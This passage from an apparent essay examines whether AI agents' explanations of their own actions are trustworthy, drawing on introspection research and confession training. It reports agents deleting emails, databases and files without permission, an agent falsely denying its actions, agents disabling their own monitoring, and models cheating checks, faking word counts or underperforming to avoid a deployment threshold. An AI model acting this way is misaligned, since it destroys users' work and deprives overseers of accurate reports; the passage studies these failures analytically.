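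A plausible policy is least useful when nobody would think of the real cause. In a case from *Would this change your answer?*, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 runs, it gave the wrong range for the numbers the function would return. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. Gemma had relied on the range the original names suggested instead of doing the calculation, although the mistake looked like a slip in arithmetic.

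The researchers collected thousands of explanations like this one, backed by experiments, and trained two Qwen models to produce similar ones. The models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Specific claims have the advantage that anyone who can rerun the model can check them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, then checks whether it does. This comes closer to the actual cause of the decision than a general policy does, because an edit that fails to change the decision is direct evidence against the explanation. Larger models succeeded more often. When prompted to base their edits on a rationale, models made smaller edits that were closer to what people consider important in the text,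 but these edits changed the models' decisions less often.

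## Is the thing that answers the thing that acted?

When someone asks a language model "Why did you do that?", "you" could refer to several things, and some of them may have changed between the act and the answer. People who type this question into a chat window usually assume that whoever acted will also reply, which is a safe assumption about a person. Researchers who rerun a model to check its explanation, by contrast, know which model they are running.

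### What "you" could refer to

In a question to a language model, "you" could refer to the weights, the numbers that training produced and that define the model. The same weights serve a huge number of conversations at once and don't change during any of them. "You" could also refer to the model as it works through the context of one conversation, or to the persona, the character the model writes as, which is a helpful assistant by default. Or it could refer to the whole product, which combines one or more models with instructions, tools, stored notes and permissions.

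A question about the model's weights concerns a general tendency, and the answer can draw on what the model learned about itself in training, as when GPT-4o reported priorities that researchers had trained into it. A question about the conversation concerns what happened in this context. If the question is about the product, the answer may lie outside the model, for example in an access key that allowed far more than anyone intended.

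In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan argues that we don't have to choose a single referent for a model's "I". Sometimes the context makes the referent clear, and sometimes we should accept the ambiguity. That works for most conversations, but an investigator looking for the cause of a deletion does have to choose, because one possible referent may have information that another lacks.

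In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the thing we talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his reasons for not identifying it with the weights: they are an abstraction, they don't change during a conversation, and they behave too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs to fit. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may move between machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles many other conversations.

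Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and sidesteps the more interesting problems. But the mechanics matter a great deal when we ask a model why it acted, because they determine what information about the act can reach the answer.

### A different model behind the same name

Chalmers holds that the quasi-agent survives a change of model, provided the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, citing research in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line, which came out as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

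Suppose a second model takes over after "His hunger". It receives the words, but it can't use the first model's stored keys and values, which work only with the weights that computed them. It has to compute its own from the text, and it might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". If someone then asked, "Why did you start with 'His hunger'?", the second model would have no access to the first model's plan for "rabbit". It could only infer a reason from the words, as any reader could.

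Some products switch models in the middle of a job. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable in August 2026 for a script to clear up agents' temporary files. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran a safety test that wiped 700 GB of data, including a week's work.

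All three models are called Claude. If Guillemot had asked "Claude" about the test, Opus 4.8 could have drawn on its own earlier activations. If he had asked about the design of the script, Opus 4.8 would have explained Fable's choices from the text alone, probably in the first person.

Moving the same model to another server matters much less, because the software there usually rebuilds almost identical keys and values by running the same weights over the same text.

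### A summary or a log

When the text of a job no longer fits in the context, many agents replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw go through her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but do nothing until she approved. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

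Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If Yue is right about the compaction, the instruction was no longer in the context when the agent deleted the emails. But her question put it back, which was enough to produce the "Yes".

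The agent had broken Yue's rule, but "I violated it" suggests that it knew the rule and ignored it, whereas Yue says the rule had been lost. Her account can't fully explain the deletions either, because the agent kept deleting after she wrote "Do not do that." After compaction, the model can base an answer on the summary, the text that followed it and anything the product saved elsewhere. It can no longer consult its activations for the text that the summary replaced.

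A new session that receives only a log may have even less information. If the same model receives the entire original context, word for word and in the same format, little information is lost. More often, someone pastes an excerpt into a fresh chat. The operator's instructions and the reasoning text may be missing, and because activations depend on all the preceding text, the same weights will process the same commands differently. The model then has to rely on what any capable reader could infer from the log and whatever it has learned about its own tendencies. It may not be able to tell whether the log records its own actions.

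### A character's reasons

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we think of a dialogue agent as playing a role. We can then describe its behaviour with words like "knows" and "thinks" without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. On this view, "I panicked" is a line that suits the character, as it would suit a nervous junior programmer in a novel.

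The character's reasons may still help to explain the model's actions. If a model chooses its commands by playing the part of a helpful assistant, then what such an assistant would be trying to do is part of the explanation. Similarly, an actor improvising as a waiter carries a real tray across the stage because the waiter has a customer to serve.

The model's role changes between the act and the question. It plays a busy programmer during the job, then a programmer who has made a terrible mistake once somebody complains. The reasons it gives in the second role have to be believable, but the role doesn't require them to match the reasons it had during the job.

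### Does a report need a lasting subject?

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models cannot introspect, whatever character they play. A fictional character's diary may read like introspection even though the character doesn't exist. The diary has a real author, but Zakharova doubts that a language model contains anyone comparable.

Introspection takes time, so on this argument a subject has to last from the state being reported until the report itself. Zakharova follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the steps of a conversation have too little psychological connection to form a lasting subject. A person's memories, beliefs and desires carry over from one moment to the next, but Zakharova argues that a model has only a written record that it reads again at each step, and that different sub-networks in different data centres may process it.

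Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries over much more than the record. When Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens and is processing the next one, it can draw on

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

links to earlier positions, from 8 sets of keys and values in each of 80 layers. Each link carries 128 numbers. Those numbers can include something like an intention, as the plan for "rabbit" shows. Sending tokens to different sub-networks doesn't break the links, because the attention layers are shared.

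Zakharova's description is much more accurate after compaction or a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin's evidence doesn't settle whether links of this kind amount to a subject, but a report can be informative without a subject, as a thermometer's reading is. Zakharova accepts that a system could report its internal states reliably, and denies only that this would be self-knowledge.

Zakharova's next objection concerns mistakes about whose state is being reported. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong about what they feel, but it would be odd for them to wonder whether the hunger is theirs. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought it essential to introspection that it can't go wrong about whose state it is. Zakharova argues that Gemini could have made this mistake when it estimated its temperature setting from the style of its own sentence, because it could have judged another model's sentence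 in the same way. Similarly, a person who reads a muddled paragraph about elephants may conclude that its author was anxious, whoever wrote it.

The objection succeeds against the temperature experiment, but it applies less directly when the text stays the same and only the activations differ. Models can still make this kind of mistake in that case. Claude did so when it relied on planted activations and accepted the word "bread" as its own, although Lindsey had written it for Claude.

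When people explain past actions, they too may be able to mistake someone else's action for their own. Philosophers disagree about whether memory rules out this mistake, as feeling hungry seems to rule out being wrong about who is hungry. Gareth Evans, for instance, held that a "memory" derived from someone else's past would not be a genuine memory. For a listener, mistaken identity is one more way "I did it because" can be false, which makes the answer less useful but not worthless.

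Finally, Zakharova objects that the lightweight definition of introspection covers far too much. Zakharova uses "lightweight" for Comșa and Shanahan's account and for a related one by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, under which a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. The counterexamples are sweating and a smart heating system whose thermostats adjust each room's temperature and send updates to the owner's phone, both of which also depend on self-monitoring.

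Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat's states aren't mental. Zakharova answers that the process could still be the same. If the thermostats' readings happened to track someone's mental states, that person could "introspect" by checking the display. This is a good reason to want a narrower definition of introspection. But suppose the heating system sends the message "The boiler went off because the bedroom reached 20 degrees" only when that is what happened. The owner then has a true and informative answer to a why question, even if the process isn't called introspection.

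### When the persona shifts

Researchers have begun to find the internal basis of the characters that models play. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes everything in a folder. When they asked the model whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. The training had moved the model along a direction in its activations that represents an "evil" character, and this changed its answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers can strengthen or suppress such a character by adding or subtracting activation along its direction.

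Another direction tracks how much the model favours a task. In the ordinary assistant, its value is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but in the evil persona it is high for phishing. So a model may not have a single set of preferences that all its personas share. If the persona has changed since the model acted, even an accurate report of the model's current preferences could give the wrong reason for the act.

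These shifts are much larger than the one from a busy assistant to a contrite one, and the experiments didn't involve accusations. But Goedecke says ordinary conversation can also shift a persona. *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke's piece on the Replit case, notes that Lemkin had asked the agent for a letter of apology. Every admission enters the context and influences what the model writes next. Goedecke therefore advises against making a model admit its mistakes, arguing that it will then act more like an incompetent assistant and make more of them. The influence of earlier text is well established, but Goedecke offers no test of the claim about further mistakes.

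### Confessions

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reports that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, gave him an unusually detailed admission in April 2026. One reader of the post scoffed that "you might as well say 'my tarot deck confessed to me'".

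gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reproduces the agent's reply, which was more informative than a tarot deck. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and another against destructive commands, and pointed out that "you never asked me to delete anything." Crane says the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. Tarot cards would not have depended on the rules he had set. The agent probably had the rules and its own commands in its context, so it could have drawn on them for this part of its answer.

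The agent also wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, a copy of the system for testing. A log could confirm that the agent hadn't checked, but it would be harder to tell from the log whether it had assumed this or never considered it. The reply opens with the rule against guessing and continues "that's exactly what I did", so the agent may have taken its explanation from the rule.

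Crane's question also directed the agent towards its own faults, but he puts much of the blame on Cursor and on Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, stored the backups with the data, and accepted an access key that Crane's team had created only for managing web addresses. The agent admitted that it hadn't read Railway's documentation but mentioned none of these problems. If Crane had asked what made the deletion possible, the same model might have given him a different list.

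Second-hand accounts can change the apparent cause too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* states that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. According to Crane, the agent was working in staging and found the key in an unrelated file. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details because some come from the chatbot.

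In the case that made news in November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, he found a message from Claude reporting that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of notes, and that nobody could restore them. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) gives the message in Polish. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

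The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes another message from Claude: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Yue's agent had likewise told her, "You're right to be upset." Claude's first sentence suggests that Baude had complained in the meantime. Its explanation had changed from an accident to carelessness, although his anger would have given it no new information about how the deletion happened.

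An accused assistant would probably take the blame like this whatever the cause. ChatGPT, for example, apologised for radish advice it had never given. Human writing contains many apologies from people who destroyed someone's work, and they usually take the blame. Posttraining favours replies that people like, and few people like an assistant that blames its tools or its user. The complaint is also in the context, and an admission of fault is the natural continuation. All of this would be equally true if Claude had followed an ambiguous instruction or lost part of its context.

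To see how weak this makes the evidence, suppose that half of such deletions happen because the model skipped an obvious check. Suppose also that an accused model blames its own carelessness in 95% of those cases and in 85% of the others. These numbers are invented, but with them the apology should raise a listener's probability that the model skipped a check only from 50% to 53%:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.53

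"Carelessness" is also vague, because it criticises the conduct without identifying the step that went wrong. A more specific excuse is easier to test, even if it sounds absurd. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that in August 2026 Claude explained a deletion with "Sorry, typo." A model doesn't type, but something similar could happen if the software that randomly chooses tokens picked an unlikely one and produced the wrong file path. That mistake should seldom recur when someone reruns the task from the same context. But the article reports that Claude had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup, and a misunderstanding like that would probably recur in many of the reruns.

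## When does the dispute about understanding change what to do with an answer?

People have different purposes in asking a model why it acted, and the dispute about understanding matters far more for some purposes than for others. An engineer may want to know what the model will do next, or which part of a system failed. A customer who has lost data may want someone to take responsibility for it. Some researchers ask models about their feelings and wishes because they want to know whether a model deserves moral consideration.

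The table compares four views of language models, from the view that they understand nothing to the view that they understand fully and have beliefs and intentions, as an adult does.

| View of the model | Predicting behaviour | Finding a fault | Holding someone to account | Judging moral status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It understands nothing | Rely on its answers as far as their track record allows | Test the answer like any other lead | Only people and companies can answer for the act, and a false answer is a faulty output | Its reports are not evidence |
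| It understands language but can't consult its own workings | The same | The same, but an outside model's leads may be as good | Still only people and companies; a false account of its reasons is a mistake | Its reports repeat what people write |
| It has some access to its own workings | The same, though the record may be better | It may name a cause no outsider would think of, which still needs a test | Still only people and companies; a false account may contradict something the model detected | Its reports may be evidence, if the access extends to feelings or desires |
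| It understands fully and has beliefs and intentions | The same, unless it answers differently when nobody can check | The same, but it may have a motive to hide the fault | It may share the blame, and it can lie | Its desires may matter in themselves, but its reports of experience still need support |

### Prediction and faults

The advice about prediction barely depends on which view of understanding you hold, because anyone can count how often predictions come true. The gains in prediction that Mayne and colleagues measured would be just as large if models understood nothing.

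On other questions, models have a bad record. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models only an abstract description of a situation and asked how they would behave in it. On average, their answers had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the models had to choose between two situations. A question about AI assistants in general reached 0.16, which suggests that much of what the models knew wasn't about themselves in particular. They also understated their rates of harmful behaviour, by 0.19 on average and by 0.42 on one benchmark, PropensityBench. A listener could correct for a constant understatement, but no correction would make these answers informative, because they hardly vary with the behaviour.

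Explanations that help are worth using, and the rest should be ignored, whether or not one thinks models understand anything. The dispute about understanding matters more when someone has to decide whether a good record on answers that can be checked extends to answers that can't. An agent with intentions might answer differently when nobody can check, while a thermometer gives the same reading either way.

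Views about understanding also matter little for finding faults, because a suggested cause can be tested the same way whoever suggested it. But they do affect which model to ask, because if models have no access to their own workings, any capable model that reads the log may suggest equally good causes. *Would this change your answer?* makes a similar point about tools that read a model's activations. It examined four published cases in which such a tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model had ignored a calculator's wrong output because it had already worked out the answer itself. An engineer looking for a fault may as well ask both the model that acted and another one, then test what they suggest.

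### Who answers for the act?

The post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that, until recently, anything that could give reasons for its actions could also be held responsible for them. Nobody could tell whether one trait implied the other, because nothing had only one of them. Language models may be the exception. A commenter replied that models can't make amends, pay penalties or be compelled to do anything, that nobody can rely on their testimony, and that they have no ongoing existence as a coherent thing.

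Most of that list has nothing to do with understanding. An agent would have no money to compensate Crane's customers however well it understood his business. The claim about compulsion is also too strong, since a developer can retrain a model or withdraw it. But if the model has no interests, retraining can only repair it, not penalize it.

A person's view of the model affects how they should read reports of an accident. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that PocketOS's agent met "a credential mismatch" and decided on its own to resolve it, despite instructions against destructive commands. This makes the agent sound like a disobedient employee. If it has no beliefs or intentions, it was a product that failed to follow its instructions, and only the people who built it, sold it or gave it access can be to blame.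 Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* traces the loss partly to people's decision to let an AI agent reach live code.

If the agent has beliefs and intentions, it may deserve some of the blame. A company could then argue that it gave a clear order and a capable agent chose to break it. Anyone who hears that argument should ask for good evidence, because companies have an interest in making it and it holds only if the strongest of the four views is true. Even if the argument is right, the company might still have to pay, since employers usually have to pay for damage their employees do at work.

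The same goes for admissions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its title from the PocketOS agent's reply. A person who said this would be accepting blame, and others could hold them to it, as Brandom's account of giving reasons requires. If the agent has no beliefs or intentions, the sentence is at best a correct comparison of the commands it ran with the rules it was given.

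### Mistakes and lies

To lie is to say something you believe to be false, normally to mislead someone. A model's false answer can therefore be a lie only if the model has beliefs and intentions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had falsely denied what it had done. A model may make a false denial because it is lying, because its context no longer contains a record of the act, or because it habitually assures users that all is well.

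If a model has no access to its own workings, a false account of its reasons is a confabulation, like the explanations people gave for choosing a photograph they had rejected. A false account from a model with some access is harder to classify. In the injection experiments, Qwen's later layers leaned strongly towards "yes" before the model answered "no". Unless the model meant to mislead, that answer was more like a reporting error than a lie.

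A complete log will help a model that is mistaken about what it did, but not one that is trying to mislead. A model that is trying to mislead also has a reason to tell the truth whenever someone can check. A researcher could test for this by asking about the same act in two contexts, one in which the user plainly has the log and one in which the log is lost. If the model denied the act only when the log was lost, that would be some evidence, on Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, that it intended to deceive. It would also make the model's track record much less useful, since researchers can only build a record from cases they can check.

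### Reports of pain and desire

Something has moral status if it deserves consideration for its own sake. Hurting a dog is wrong partly because of what it does to the dog, not only because it upsets the owner. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) ask whether a model's statements about itself could help show that it has moral status. People usually find out whether someone is in pain by asking. Perez and Long cite a survey of consciousness researchers in which the four most popular measures of conscious perception all relied on subjects' reports. Only 3% of those researchers ruled out conscious machines.

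Perez and Long don't think anyone should believe what current models say about their own pain or desires. A model may write "I am in pain" because people write it, because raters rewarded such replies, or because it was instructed to. They propose training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, such as whether the model can access the internet, how accurately it will answer questions on some topic, and "Why did you answer the way you did?" The researchers would leave whole categories of question out of the training to see whether the skill carried over to them. If it did, they would ask about pain and desire, where nobody knows the answers.

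Under the proposal, developers would have to train the model to be truthful in general, limit the influence of text that tells it what to say about consciousness, and avoid giving it any incentive to answer one way or the other. The model's reports should be consistent across different wordings and across similar models. Researchers should also be able to trace them to internal states that could plausibly be the ones reported.

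To find out how much a report owes to looking inward, Perez and Long would train a second model on similar questions that don't require it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first model says it feels pain 30% of the time and the second says so 10% of the time. The odds ratio is then

(0.3 / 0.7) / (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 3.9

A ratio above 1 means that training on self-knowledge made the model more likely to report pain. Perez and Long would count that as evidence for pain, and a ratio below 1 as evidence against it. The method works only if the two sets of training questions are otherwise alike, because a change in the model's style could also affect the ratio.

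A person's view of the model matters most for questions about experiences such as pain. If models can't consult their own workings, they have no skill to carry over from questions about accuracy to questions about pain. Perez and Long also accept that no self-report could persuade someone who thinks only living organisms can be conscious, or who thinks conscious experience in the relevant sense doesn't exist.

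Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that the training would work as hoped. In *Would this change your answer?*, small models learned to predict their own behaviour, but they did no better than outsiders with the same training. A model can therefore improve at checkable questions without learning to introspect.

A model with beliefs and intentions might still have no experiences. On some views, its desires alone would give it moral status, and its answers to "What do you want?" would then matter a great deal. But a model with desires might also benefit from misreporting them, so Perez and Long want to remove such incentives first.

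### Working through a deletion

Suppose Nadia, an oral historian, asks an agent to free up space on her laptop, and it deletes a folder called "interviews_old", which held recordings of people over 80. When she asks why, she can treat the agent's reply as a hypothesis, whatever she thinks about machine understanding.

She should stop the agent and save its context, its log and a copy of her remaining files before she asks anything, because her questions will add to the context and may trigger compaction.

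She should then ask a neutral question, such as "What led to the deletion of interviews_old? If you can't tell, say so." A question like "Why were you so careless?" suggests an answer. Models differ in how readily they admit to faults. In a test from *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations.

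Nadia can also use a check that Perez and Long suggest, which is to ask leading questions in opposite directions. If the agent agrees that it deleted the folder because of its name, and in another copy of the conversation agrees that the name had nothing to do with it, she knows that it is agreeing with whatever she suggests. Neutral wording rules out an answer that her accusation created, but not one that the agent would give to anybody whose files had disappeared.

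Suppose the agent replies that "old" in the folder's name suggested an outdated version. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, Nadia should put the same question to 20 fresh copies of the saved context. If the copies give many different reasons, the original reply was largely due to chance. If 16 of them cite the name, she can rule out chance as the main explanation.

Agreement among the copies doesn't show that the name was the cause. They have the same weights and are given the same text, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

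She needs to draw a prediction from the agent's answer. If the folder's name was the cause, the agent should delete the folder less often under a different name. "I was careless" would have been too vague to give her a prediction. It also helps to write down a rival explanation that the agent didn't offer. She had asked for more space, so the agent may have deleted the folder because it was the largest.

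To test both explanations, Nadia rebuilds the original folders with dummy files of the same names and sizes, and restores the context to the point just before the deletion. She should do this on a machine with nothing valuable on it. In TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped out 48,218 files of a live project in under two minutes. She runs each version 30 times:

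| Version | Runs in which the agent deletes the folder |
|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Folder renamed "interviews_over_80" | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Original name, but much smaller files | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Renaming the folder changed the rate by 7 percentage points, and shrinking it changed the rate by 70. *Would this change your answer?* counted an edit as changing a model's behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. By that standard, the folder's size affected the behaviour and its name did not, even though 16 copies had given the name as the reason.

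The rerun shows that the deletion didn't depend on the name in this situation. The name might still matter for a smaller folder, so a careful investigator would also change the name and size together. She would try several new names, since the meaning of any one of them might also affect what the agent does. If the agent had deleted the folder in only 1 of the 30 original runs, the deletion would have been largely a matter of chance, and 30 more runs could hardly show what made it more likely.

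Nadia could start with the log, which is the easiest check and can refute claims about events. If the agent says it opened the recordings and found duplicates, but the log contains no command that opened them, she can reject the claim without a rerun. If the log shows that the agent sorted the folders by size just before the deletion, that supports the rival explanation, but it doesn't show that the agent would have kept a smaller folder. In the PocketOS case, a log could likewise show whether the credential mismatch came before the deletion, and reruns with matching credentials could show whether the mismatch made a difference.

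Most users can't rerun an agent's whole job, but developers can, and it need not be expensive. In *Would this change your answer?*, another model ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each puzzling behaviour, for about $1 to $2. Most of those behaviours were single replies, and long jobs would cost more.

These experiments found causes that users couldn't have seen. One model had invented a file name for a tool it was using. The operator had told it to respond with "NO other text", so it couldn't mention that the file was missing. When the researchers removed that rule, the model pointed out the problem. An apology for carelessness would have hidden this cause.

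Reruns work only for causes that someone can edit. If the model suspected it was being tested but never wrote that down, the suspicion is much harder to remove. Tools that read activations might help with such causes one day, but the three kinds in that study didn't help a model predict the effects of edits any better than it could from the transcript alone. One tool's descriptions stated only 0.6% of the true claims that one thing had caused another.

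### Training models to confess

Developers can try to make the answers more accurate instead of testing every one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes training models to admit their own failings. After replying to the user, the model receives a system message requesting a separate report, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its reply should have followed, including implied ones, says whether it followed each of them, and notes any uncertainties. Another model grades the confession for honesty alone, and that grade never affects the reward for the reply. So a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

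OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI counts this as a share of all replies, so the proportion of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have concealed or overlooked about one failure in nine if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, but nearly half if it misbehaved in 10%. OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when it had misbehaved.

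In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. It then wrote in its confession that it had failed to meet the requirement.

OpenAI used tasks like this to test the effect of a weak grader. It trained a model's replies and confessions using a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write replies that fooled the grader, so the grader's judgements of the replies became less accurate over time. The model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases in which it had broken the rule.

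Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by what earns the most reward. A confession that admits the fault pays better than one that denies it if

P(grader accepts a true admission) > P(grader accepts a false denial)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating is then the better strategy for the reply. In the confession, falsely denying the cheating may also have a 50% chance of success, but admitting it is likely to do better, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

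The inequality also shows where the method could fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grader would miss a subtle shortcut 99% of the time and would reject 3% of honest descriptions of it as confused. An admission would then succeed 97% of the time and a denial 99% of the time, so training would reward the denial. Word counts are easy to check once the model has admitted the problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that are hard to notice and explain.

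When the model didn't confess a failure, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. So confessions seem to reduce concealment more than they reduce mistakes, and Nadia's agent might not have seen the deletion as something to confess.

Confessions are also better at reporting what a model did than why. Barak and colleagues used a test that told the model it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After the training, the model appeared to confess less often on this test. When they read the confessions, they found that in most of the cases where it seemed not to have confessed, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. In other tests, which measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the model's reasoning text. Barak and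 colleagues add that a confession may answer the questions people ask without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

A model's confession could draw on activations from its original reply, because the same model produces both. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. If the two were equally accurate, the model would probably be judging from the text alone, as any reader could.

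When the weights are shared, training for honest confessions could also make the model worse at its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona into a small set of extra weights, which the software switches off while the model does its ordinary work.

Rewarding accurate reports can make a model more likely to report a broken rule when it broke one. This answers the sceptic's claim that a model without understanding can be right only by luck. But it doesn't show that the model understands, just as adjusting a thermometer can make its readings more accurate without showing that it knows what heat is.

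The method achieves less for the other purposes. It depends on a promise that nothing in a confession will count against the model, whereas a person who takes responsibility accepts that their admission may count against them. It also wouldn't make reports of pain trustworthy, because a grader can't check them and would reward whichever report seemed most convincing.
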